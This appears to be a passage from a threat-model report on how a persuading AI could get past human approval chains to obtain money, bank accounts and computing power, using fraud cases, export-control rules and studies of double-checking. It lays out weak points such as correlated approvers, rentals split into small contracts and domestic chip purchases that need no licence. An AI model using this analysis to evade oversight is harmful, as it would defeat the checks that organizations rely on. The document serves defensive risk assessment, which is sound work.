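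Adding approvers reduces only the second part of the sum, so the total can't fall below c·p, which is 0.09 in this example, however many people must sign. The table shows the chance of success when p is 0.3.

| Approvers required | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 10.9% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.2% | 18.1% |
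| Any number, at best | 0% | 3% | 9% | 18% |

Two approvers with a c of 0.1 give about as much protection as three with a c of 0.3, and more than any number of approvers with a c of 0.6. A company that has two approvers and money for only one improvement may do better to separate them than to hire a third.

An organization can estimate c by sending its approvers faulty requests as a test. With two approvers, c is the correlation between their decisions. Suppose each approves 30 out of 100 faulty requests. If they judged independently, they would both approve about 9. If they both approve 20, then c is (0.20 − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.09), or about 0.52.

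The model is crude, since real colleagues usually share some of their judgment but not all of it. Approvals can also be correlated when the approvers never speak, because they all see the same request and some requests are more convincing than others. Suppose half of an AI's requests would each convince any given approver with probability 0.5, and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but three approvers judging separately would all agree 6.3% of the time, more than double the 2.7% calculated from the average. Extra approvers still help in this case, but less than the simple formula predicts.

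Persuasion tends to raise c. If the same AI briefs both approvers, they share a source. If it persuades only the first, she becomes the second one's source, and she may be more convincing than the AI was. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their persuasion contests between strangers, and they note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Payment frauds have succeeded in which two people believed the same false story. If the approvers are copies of one AI system, they might share even more of their errors.

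### Second people who added little

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether two people catch an automated aid's mistakes better than one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such an aid instead of looking for information oneself. The study compared two-person crews with people working alone, all monitoring a system with an aid that sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave a directive that other information in front of them contradicted. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to overlook the problem or follow the wrong directive.

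Both crew members had other information available, so the second person could have caught the error. They seem to have relied on the same aid, which means a high c in the model. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid had failed to report. This is discouraging for an office where an AI assistant prepares the briefing, because warnings may teach staff to question the assistant's recommendations without helping them notice what it left out.

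Hospitals provide evidence from real work, because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double-check, but rarely independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had worked out. Primed double-checks led to no fewer errors than a check by one nurse, and the errors were no less serious.

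A manager reading the hospital's records would have seen two signatures and excellent compliance. If a second check makes no difference, c in the model is close to 1 and the table's bottom row approaches 30%.

On the same wards, Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked without being required to. Nurses may ask for a second opinion when they have a real doubt and a colleague has time to think about it. But the study was observational, and the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful to begin with.

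Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), whose team overlaps with Westbrook's, reviewed the wider hospital evidence in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found 13 studies, only three of them randomized trials. They concluded there was too little evidence to say that two checkers are better than one. Most of the studies comparing one checker with two hadn't established whether the second check was independent, so they can't show that independent checks fail.

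A second checker may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. The same staff found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, so they probably didn't skip items for lack of skill.

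### Colleagues who made a difference

In other experiments, a second person changed the outcome completely. The best-known workplace example began with a finding about nurses acting alone. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses on duty and order a dose of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a harmless placebo. The dose was twice the maximum on the label, and hospital rules didn't allow nurses to act on such telephone orders. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them.

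Hofling's study is one of the few direct measurements of p for a breach of procedure. It found a p of 0.95 with a human caller who had no special skill at persuasion. When Hofling's team described the situation to another 12 nurses, ten said they would not have given the drug, which shows how badly people predict such behavior. Estimates like those in Levy's survey may contain the same error.

In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment but used Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to their colleagues. This time only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose.

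The design can't show how much of the fall from 95% to 11% came from nurses being able to consult colleagues. The nurses also knew the drug, which gave them their own grounds for thinking the dose was wrong. More than ten years had also passed, and nurses may have become readier to challenge doctors. This uncertainty matters less to an assessor than to a psychologist, because a good control can provide both an approver who knows the subject and someone for that approver to ask.

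Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale isolated the effect of colleagues more clearly. A researcher told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram placed each participant beside two actors posing as fellow participants, both of whom refused to continue partway through. Only four of 40 participants then continued to the maximum.

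The two actors showed the participants that a person could refuse and that nothing terrible followed, but told them nothing new about the shocks. Having other people present doesn't always encourage refusal. In another version, which Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), someone else gave the shocks while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. A clerk who issues a check that a supervisor has already approved is in much the same position as those participants.

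Milgram's result has little bearing on dual authorization when both signatures are compulsory, because the first refusal blocks the payment whether or not it influences the other signer. That influence matters a great deal when the AI can try someone else. In the $5 million example, the AI was almost certain to find a willing department head among the 12 if each decided alone. If the first to refuse tells the other 11 why, each of them should be less likely to agree, and the AI loses much of the benefit of having so many people to ask.

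### What makes a check independent

The second people who helped had separate information that the crew members and most of the double-checking nurses lacked or didn't use. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the right dose from their own training. Having such information is probably the most important condition, because careful attention to a persuader's argument is a poor substitute for it. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the partner had made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. An approver who reads the request twice is therefore still relying on whoever wrote it. She needs to get a fact from somewhere else, without going through that person or an AI assistant they both use.

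A second approver adds a real check only if she is free to refuse. An approver who reports to the person making the request, or who has seen a colleague suffer for blocking one, may have excellent information and still sign. Milgram's participants could have stopped at any time, but most did so only after seeing others stop. An assessor can ask who decides the approver's pay and what happened to the last person who refused a request.

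Both conditions take time. The double-checks that Westbrook's team observed took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, even though few of them were independent. A company that spent as long on 1,000 payments a month would use about two-thirds of one employee's working hours, and real inquiries would take longer. That is a good reason to check fewer things properly. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, cites advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices to use independent double-checks selectively, so that they don't turn into a ritual. In the survey, units that double-checked the preparation of only the riskiest drugs detected errors better than units that double-checked everything.

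Having more time to decide should help against an AI persuader in particular, since the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write at their speed. A rule against approving a large purchase on the day the request arrives wouldn't make the AI write more slowly, but it would give the approver time to check other sources before she answers.

If the second approver has no information of her own, c is close to 1. If she can't refuse, or has no time to look, her probability of agreeing is close to 1 whatever the first approver thinks. In each case, the step succeeds with a probability close to p, about the same as if the first approver had signed alone.

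## Money: payments, bank checks and audits

Payments offer some of the best evidence on whether a second check works, because companies record who approved what, and prosecutors and courts sometimes publish the details when a large payment goes wrong. The $5 million transfer in the earlier count began with a department head's request. The process of paying for goods usually starts before such a request, and people keep checking the payment long after it is made.

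### From supplier set-up to audit

Suppose the same invented company wants to buy $5 million of computer equipment from a supplier it has never used.

| Stage | Who can stop or question it | What that person looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier set-up | A clerk who adds suppliers to the payment system | Whether the supplier exists and owns the bank account it has given |
| Order | The department head | Whether her team needs the equipment |
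| Delivery | A warehouse employee | Whether the goods have arrived |
| Invoice matching | An accounts clerk | Whether the invoice agrees with the order and the delivery record |
| Approval | The CFO or her deputy | Whether the company should spend the money |
| Release | A treasury officer | Whether the payment has the right approval |
| Bank's checks | Software, and a bank employee if it raises an alert | Whether the order is really the customer's and whether it looks unusual |
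| Reconciliation | An accountant, the next morning | Whether the bank statement agrees with the company's books |
| Audit | An outside auditor, months later | Whether the accounts as a whole are right |

Six employees can stop this payment before the money leaves, compared with three in the earlier count, and so can the bank. But most of the six check whether the payment is genuine, and only the department head and the CFO consider whether the company should buy the equipment at all.

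The amount of protection therefore depends on which part of the story is false. If the supplier doesn't exist, the set-up clerk, the warehouse employee and the accounts clerk each have a good chance of finding out. But if an AI has persuaded the department head that her team needs equipment it doesn't need, the supplier is real, the boxes arrive and the invoice matches the order. Four of her colleagues can do their jobs perfectly without noticing anything wrong, so only the CFO is likely to refuse.

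Approval limits determine whether the CFO sees the request. A company might let a department head approve up to $50,000 alone and the CFO up to $5 million, and send anything larger to the board. These limits apply to each payment separately unless somebody adds up related payments.

Some payments also skip stages. A deposit on a confidential acquisition involves no delivery, so the warehouse has nothing to confirm and the accounts clerk has nothing to match. That leaves the set-up clerk, whoever asks for the payment, the CFO and a treasury officer. If the CFO asks for the payment, the others probably all work for her. Most of the frauds below involved payments of this kind, so an assessor should ask which stages an exceptional payment still has to pass.

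Invoice matching can also fail for ordinary purchases. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Individuals Charged With $19 Million Fraudulent Invoicing Scheme*, prosecutors accused four brothers of manipulating Amazon's vendor system.

Reconciliation catches payments that nobody recorded and amounts that don't agree. It won't catch a foolish payment that everyone approved and recorded correctly, because the two sets of figures will match. Auditors usually examine a sample of transactions and concentrate on errors large enough to mislead someone reading the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, the threshold would be $10 million, twice the size of this payment. An auditor who looked at the purchase would find an order, a delivery record, an invoice and the right signatures.

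### Two banks and one alleged fraud

The nearest evidence on whether talk alone can get money out of a company comes from impersonation fraud, in which criminals pose as a senior executive and ask an employee to send a payment. On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of doing this on a large scale. The title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) could mislead readers of AI takeover stories. Brinsa points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the indictment itself uses the ordinary term "artificial intelligence". People allegedly ran the scheme, using AI to copy voices and faces.

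None of this has been proved in court. The three men are awaiting extradition. Lawyers for one of them deny the charges (Heaton, 2026, *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*).

Prosecutors say a group impersonating chief executives and lawyers took about $129 million. It targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, often through their accounting departments, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story. An employee would hear from a supposed chief executive about a confidential deal, then from a supposed outside lawyer who said where to send the money.

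In October 2024, an employee at a New York investment bank fell for an alleged scheme and authorized a transfer of $2.85 million. The bank's operations department stopped the transfer at the last moment, according to Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026). About a month later, an employee at a Rhode Island bank fell for the same alleged scheme, and the bank lost $2,684,580, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026).

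Brinsa found only half a sentence in the indictment about the New York back office stepping in, and it gives no reason. Somebody there may have known that no such deal existed, or the payment may have broken a rule about new recipients. It also isn't public whether a second person at the Rhode Island bank looked at the payment and was satisfied. The two cases show that a second group of people can stop a payment after the first person has been completely deceived, but not how often this happens.

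With the supposed lawyer involved, the employee seemed to have two people vouching for the deal, but both were part of the same operation, so c was 1 in the shared-error model. Heaton thinks the lawyer's role was to prevent anyone from checking, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* reports an allegation that one defendant persuaded employees not to discuss the transaction with colleagues. That would have denied the employees the advantage of the nurses in the Valium experiment, who could ask one another about a suspicious order.

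But the New York employee didn't have to decide to ask anyone. The payment went to the back office because the money couldn't leave any other way. Unlike advice to consult a colleague when in doubt, a compulsory check doesn't depend on the deceived person having any doubts.

### A chairman who really did give the order

Results about impersonation are hard to apply to persuasion by an AI. An employee deceived by an impostor thinks an authorized superior is asking, so the impostor has to pass as that superior but hardly needs to argue that the payment is wise. An AI assistant speaking as itself lacks that authority and would have to convince the employee that the payment is wise.

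In another respect, the impostor has a harder task than an AI that persuades the real chief executive. The company can expose the impostor by calling the chief executive on a number it already has, but a chief executive persuaded by an AI would confirm the request.

Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, came closer to that situation than the American victims did. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), in February 2026 Fideuram's then chairman received a message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and the bank sent €95 million. Reuters relied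 on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

The chairman really had given the instruction, so if the finance staff had called him to check, he would have confirmed it. They could have caught the error only by asking whether the foreign transaction existed, which would have meant questioning his reasons or going around him to Intesa. How many staff handled the transfers, and whether any objected, isn't public. At least two people must have been involved, but probably only the chairman judged whether the bank should pay.

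Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which recovered about €53 million, or 56% of the money. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) puts the amount still missing at €36 million or more. Those figures leave about €6 million unexplained.

A large wire transfer is legally final once the bank has sent it, but the money can still be recovered because it has to sit in another bank, at least briefly, and that bank can freeze it. *Fraudulent Wire Transfers*, an alert from the law firm Nelson Mullins, notes that the sooner the victim tells the banks, the more there is left to freeze. In 2024, the FBI's recovery team froze about two-thirds of the money at stake in the roughly 3,000 cases it took on.

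A company that in good faith pays a real supplier a fair price for equipment it doesn't need is less able to recover its money than a victim of fraud. The supplier hasn't stolen anything, so the receiving bank has no fraud to act on. At best, the company can cancel an unfinished order or sell the equipment.

### More people with the same false belief

Fideuram's chairman apparently decided alone, but other companies have lost money even though two or three people considered the payment. In March 2018, fraudsters posing as the head of the French cinema group Pathé asked the managing director of its Dutch company to send money for a confidential acquisition. She discussed the request with her finance director, and over the following weeks they sent about €19.2 million. The transfers stopped when Pathé's head office asked about them. The two directors could talk freely, but everything they knew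 about the supposed acquisition came from the fraudsters.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth about HK$200 million ($25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Most participants in Milgram's experiment stopped when they saw two other people refuse, but the Arup employee's apparent colleagues were all content to go ahead.

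A payment that needs several approvals can go wrong without fraud. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan years early. Three people had to agree to the payment: one who entered it, one who checked it and a senior manager who gave the final approval. Evidence at the later trial showed that all three had misunderstood the same setting in the bank's loan software and thought the principal would stay inside the bank. Staff noticed the error when they reviewed the payments the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for Citibank two years later.

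| Case | People involved before the money moved | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York investment bank, 2024 (alleged) | One employee and the back office | The employee believed the impostors | The back office stopped the wire |
| Rhode Island bank, 2024 (alleged) | At least one employee | The employee believed the impostors, and no later check stopped the wire | No successful control is public |
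| Fideuram, 2026 | The chairman and at least one person in finance | Finance carried out a genuine order based on a false story | The bank noticed quickly and recovered about 56% |
| Arup, 2024 | One employee is known | The employee trusted the people on a video call | A question to head office, after 15 transfers |
| Pathé Netherlands, 2018 | Two directors | Neither had any separate information | A question from head office, after €19.2 million had gone |
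| Citibank, 2020 | Three approvers | All three misunderstood the same software | A review the next day |

Nothing in these cases suggests that adding people helped by itself. Citibank had the most approvers and made by far the largest wrong payment. The people who found the errors at Pathé and Arup worked at head office, so they knew there was no deal. They weren't necessarily harder to fool than the people who made the payments.

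A group could require someone at head office to confirm any confidential acquisition before a subsidiary pays for it. This would add only one person, but unlike the others, that person would know whether the acquisition was real. The rule would have protected Pathé's Dutch company against its impostors. It wouldn't protect a group whose real chief executive had been persuaded to make a foolish acquisition. That requires a board that examines the deal itself.

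### Opening a business account

An AI that gets money out of a company gains little unless the money goes somewhere that serves its plan. The money might go directly to a supplier of something useful. Otherwise someone else has to hold it, because an AI can't open a bank account in its own name.

Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a bank asks for a company's registration documents and the identities of the people who own or control it. The bank then checks those names against sanctions lists, asks what the business does and how much money it expects to move, and gives the customer a risk rating. Afterward, it monitors whether the account's activity matches what the customer described.

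The number of people who must agree depends on how risky the company seems. For a low-risk company, software may do everything, and perhaps no bank employee makes a decision. A riskier application may need an analyst, a compliance officer and a senior manager, any of whom can refuse it. The customer also needs at least one real person willing to put their name to the company. The total could therefore range from one person to four.

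A case from Rhode Island shows how much a single account holder can do. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that a California man had pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiracy to commit money laundering, in a scheme that took nearly $9 million from companies, individuals and a town. According to ABC6's *US Attorney*, he allegedly opened more than 40 accounts in his own name and the names of companies he had created, and about $7.6 million of the money went into them. The scheme relied on break-ins to victims' computer networks, so it is poor evidence on persuasion. It is better evidence on bank checks because, if the allegation is right, banks approved more than 40 accounts for one real person and his companies.

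Know-your-customer (KYC) checks gave the police a name, since the accounts belonged to somebody they could find. But the scheme took money from the town in January 2023, and the arrest came 22 months later, in November 2024. A fast takeover plan could be over by then.

Cryptocurrency partly avoids the problem, since anyone with the right software can create a wallet without asking a bank. The defendants in the $129 million case allegedly turned their proceeds into cryptocurrency, as did whoever took Fideuram's missing millions. But in both cases the money passed through bank accounts first. Companies hold most of their cash in banks, so an AI trying to take it would usually need at least one bank account to move it through, and a person to hold that account.

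An AI that depends on an account holder is vulnerable because that person can legally spend the money, refuse to pass it on, or tell the bank everything. The AI has to keep the person's agreement for as long as it needs the account, or move the money out very quickly. The persuasion experiments suggest that a change of opinion fades over months unless something sustains it.

### What audits and tips find

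Checks made after payment matter more for a plan that takes months. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey, which covered 1,921 cases, gives a rough idea of which checks catch insiders who lie. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and about half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit found 14%, management review 13% and outside auditors 3%. The typical fraud had been running for a year when somebody discovered it.

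The importance of tips both helps and hinders a takeover that relies only on persuasion. People report colleagues they suspect of dishonesty, and a sincere engineer gives them little to suspect. But an AI that approaches many employees gives each of them a chance to report it, and they don't need an auditor's training to find it odd that an assistant keeps arguing for a payment.

Several people can also defeat a control together. In recent editions of the survey, more than half of the cases involved two or more people, and schemes with three or more had median losses around four times those of people acting alone. The survey covers only frauds that succeeded for a time, so it leaves out every dishonest clerk who gave up because he would have needed an accomplice. Its figures therefore don't show how much fraud an organization prevents by requiring several people to agree.

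In *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses three senior managers at the American subsidiary of Telekom Malaysia of fraudulently taking more than $20 million between July 2020 and February 2026. It alleges that they deceived auditors, supervisors, suppliers and customers during the fraud.

The parent company approved the subsidiary's major contracts but relied on the subsidiary's managers for information about American deals. In one alleged transaction, the customer signed a contract for six terabytes of network capacity, while the parent company received a contract for eight at the same price of about $54 million. A phone call between the parent company and the customer would probably have revealed the difference.

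The parent also asked to interview an employee and to see photographs of a business trip. Prosecutors allege that the managers responded with false evidence, including an impostor who used AI to look like the employee on a video call. The requests were sensible, but the parent sent them through the same people whose honesty was in question. An internal investigation eventually uncovered the scheme, and the company reported it to prosecutors in April 2026.

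The managers in this case allegedly knew what they were doing and had a $20 million incentive to continue. Employees who sincerely believed what an AI had told them would be less likely to forge a contract, and would presumably give an auditor the customer's real phone number. But the Telekom Malaysia case still shows the danger of a head office approving large decisions based only on what its local managers say, since those managers could also be honest but mistaken.

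### Attempts that nobody publishes

Payment controls probably work more often than these cases suggest, because stopped attempts are rarely published. A bank that loses €95 million may have to explain the loss to regulators, prosecutors and eventually newspapers, but a clerk who rejects a strange payment request usually has no need to tell anyone outside the organization.

Published cases can make controls look much less effective than they are. Suppose controls stop 99% of 100,000 attempted frauds, and half of the successful frauds become public but only one in 1,000 of the stopped ones does. Then 500 of the 1,000 successful frauds and 99 of the 99,000 stopped ones become public, so about 83% of the published cases show a control failing.

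The New York investment bank's success is public only because prosecutors charged people with other thefts. Victims also keep quiet, so successful frauds look rarer than they are. The loss at Fideuram happened in February 2026 but didn't reach the newspapers until September. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the FBI urged other companies that might have been victims to come forward.

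The November indictment is unusual because it comes with a rough number of attempts. The six losses listed by ABC News total about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, there were about 24 victims in all, or about 103 if the others lost only $1 million each. "Thousands" of targets must mean at least 2,000, so the scheme would have succeeded against between 1% and 5% of them, or a smaller share if the group targeted more.

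This estimate is crude, and many of the targets may simply have ignored an email. Still, it is ten to fifty times the one-in-1,000 chance in the earlier example of three independent approvers. We would expect this if some companies let a single person send millions, or if their second approvers mostly trust the first.

With a success rate of a few percent, the alleged fraudsters took about $129 million in roughly 20 months. That made them rich, but it might not pay for a takeover. At that pace, they would need more than 60 years to collect $5 billion. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses in 2024 from business email compromise, the broader category of fraud in which criminals use hacked or imitated email to redirect payments. Those losses were reported in over 21,000 complaints, so $5 billion is nearly twice what all the criminals in those complaints took in a year.

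An AI could run many more conversations at once than a criminal gang can. But each attempt warns somebody, and banks share what they learn about suspicious accounts. A hundredfold increase in this kind of fraud would be hard to miss, and companies that now put up with loose controls because their losses are small would have a strong reason to tighten them.

An assessor working with a particular organization can use its own records instead of published cases. Its finance department and bank should be able to list the payments they held or rejected over the past year, who stopped each one and what that person knew. If the list is empty, either nobody has attempted an improper payment or nobody is checking, and a few harmless test requests would help to tell which.

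## Computing power, chips and laboratory supplies

An AI that got $5 million out of a company would still have to buy computing power, chips or laboratory supplies from someone. Most sellers care only whether the customer can pay. But sellers of advanced chips sometimes have to find out where the chips will end up, and many suppliers of synthetic DNA check both the customer and the order. These checks can mean that people outside the buyer's organization must also approve the purchase.

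The number of people that computing power, chips and laboratory supplies add to a plan depends mostly on the quantity needed. One person can often rent a few chips or order a small parcel for a laboratory, so an assessor has to ask how much of each resource the plan needs.

### Renting computing power

The quickest way to get computing power is to rent it from a cloud provider, a company that lets customers use its data centers over the internet. A new customer typically gives a name, a phone number and a payment card, and software approves the account. Providers usually limit how many advanced chips a new account can use, so a customer who needs more has to ask.

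Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour. The customer is the invented company from the earlier examples, where a department head can spend up to $50,000 alone and anything over $5 million goes to the board. The board has seven members and needs four votes to approve a purchase.

| Rental | Cost | Customer's side | Provider's side | People who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for a month | $17,000 | A department head | Usually software, sometimes an employee who raises the limit | 1 or 2 |
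| 760 chips for a year | $20 million | A department head, the CFO and four directors | A salesperson and a credit analyst | 8 |
| 50,000 chips for a year | $1.3 billion | The same six and a lender | The same two and an executive who commits the machines | At least 10 |

Eight chips are enough to run one copy of many large models. Leading AI companies train new models on clusters of 50,000 chips or more, so an AI would need something on the scale of the bottom row to build a successor or run thousands of copies of itself.

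The eight people in the middle row provide fewer than eight independent checks. The credit analyst considers whether the customer can pay, and the salesperson probably earns a commission if the deal goes through. The directors read a paper from the CFO, who may have taken its main claims from the department head. Perhaps only the CFO will closely examine whether the company needs the chips, as with the $5 million equipment purchase.

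An AI could also try to avoid large contracts by persuading many people to sign small ones. If a thousand people each rented eight chips, it would have 8,000 chips for about $17 million a month. Chips spread across a thousand accounts would be poorly suited to training a large model, because the machines have to exchange data constantly, but they could run a thousand separate copies. But each renter would get a new bill every month. Since the effect of a single conversation mostly fades over time, the AI would have to keep persuading all of them, and any one of them could ask the provider what was going on.

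The number of people who must agree is probably lowest inside an AI company, which already has the chips. A researcher there can often start a job within her team's allowance without asking anyone, so if the model she works with convinces her that a long experiment is worth running, no one else has to approve it. A much larger job needs a manager to take chips away from another team, and that team has good reason to ask what the experiment is for. This could be a better check than a second signature, because the team loses chips if a bad request goes through.

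### The chip rule of November 2026

Banks have to find out who their customers are, but US law has required much less of cloud providers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify their foreign customers' identities. A data center abroad could rent advanced US chips to a company that wasn't allowed to buy them. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 government opinion that letting someone use a computer remotely isn't an export.

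A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, closes part of the gap. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is meant to bring remote use into line with the existing limits on shipping chips, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the main requirement. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center that already has its chips later starts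 serving such companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, the number in the middle row of the table. The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of data centers that work as one.

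A supplier therefore has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer and how much computing power that customer will get. It can't protect itself by not asking, because US export rules treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

But the supplier doesn't have to ask what the computing power is for, unless some other rule requires it. Suppose an AI has persuaded the managers of an Ohio company to rent 50,000 chips. The company can truthfully say that it is American, so nobody else has to approve the rental under the new requirement. If the company had a Chinese parent, at least one government licensing officer would also have to approve it.

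The rule also does not cover smaller rentals, and it keeps part of the old exemption for remote access. It may change, since the government is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers already serving the restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February, to obtain a license.

The rule could still help indirectly, even if nobody wrote it with AI takeover in mind. A provider that has to add up its customers' use by ultimate owner will keep better records of who is using its chips, which could make it easier to notice that many small accounts have the same owner.

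### Buying servers

Buying hardware takes longer than renting it and involves more people. The table below shows how many people would have to agree before the invented company could install 750 AI servers costing $170 million, the size of an order in one of the criminal cases discussed later.

| Stage | Who can refuse | What they look at | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal approval | A department head, the CFO and four directors | Whether the company needs the servers | 6 |
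| Supplier's due diligence | A salesperson and a compliance employee | Who the buyer is and where the servers will go | 2 |
| Chip maker's review, for some orders | An employee of the chip maker | Whether the named user is real | 1 |
| Export license, for some destinations | A government licensing officer | The destination, the user and the intended use | At least 1 |
| Installation | The operator of a data center | Whether there is enough space, power and cooling | 1 |
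| Inspection | An auditor or government officer | Whether the servers are where they should be | Too late to count |

That makes nine people for a purchase within the United States and at least 11 for an export that needs a license and a chip maker's review. At the same price, a single server would cost about $227,000. The invented company could buy one if a department head and the CFO agreed, and a rich individual would need only the seller's agreement.

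An AI could persuade a data center's operator to install 750 servers with eight advanced chips each, but the operator would still need enough power to run them. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so together they would use about as much electricity as several thousand American homes.

Licensing brings in people who have no stake in the sale. Since January 15, 2026, officials have considered applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists independent testing in the United States among the conditions. The exporter must also describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Crowell & Moring's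 *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that the licensing requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate.

The people who review chip exports would probably never see the purchase most relevant to a persuasion-only takeover. An American company buying chips for its own data center in America isn't exporting anything, so it needs no export license. Only the company's own managers are likely to ask whether it should have the chips.

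The November rule extended licensing to chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. But it excludes sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them.

### Two alleged smuggling schemes

In March 2026, US prosecutors brought two cases, each charging three people with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. The alleged motive in both was money, and prosecutors don't claim that an AI persuaded anyone. The cases therefore don't provide a value for p, but they are useful evidence about how many people a large diversion of hardware involves and which checks can stop it.

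The group that failed had no known helper inside the company selling the servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers in the names of companies in Thailand. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. He signed a statement that the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

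Staff at the server maker became suspicious when English asked them to include Zheng and Kelly in an email discussion about the compliance review. They pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and that the discussion included nobody from the supposed buyer in Thailand. The chip maker then tried to verify the Thai user and couldn't. The sale never went through, and neither did another order for 500 servers that English placed in April 2024 for a second Thai company.

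CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the government had also received an anonymous tip with screenshots of the group's emails. Tips exposed more frauds than audits did in the survey of fraud examiners, and here too someone who had seen the plan reported it. The server maker put the first order on hold and refunded the payment. Nvidia told CRN that the case proved its checks work well. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and one failed scheme doesn't show how many others succeed. Still, two companies appear to have reviewed the order separately, and each found a problem.

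The other scheme allegedly succeeded for about two years. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say many of the servers then went to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025. At the price per server in the Zheng case, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. If each held eight chips, they would contain nearly 90,000 chips, more than the bottom row of the rental table.

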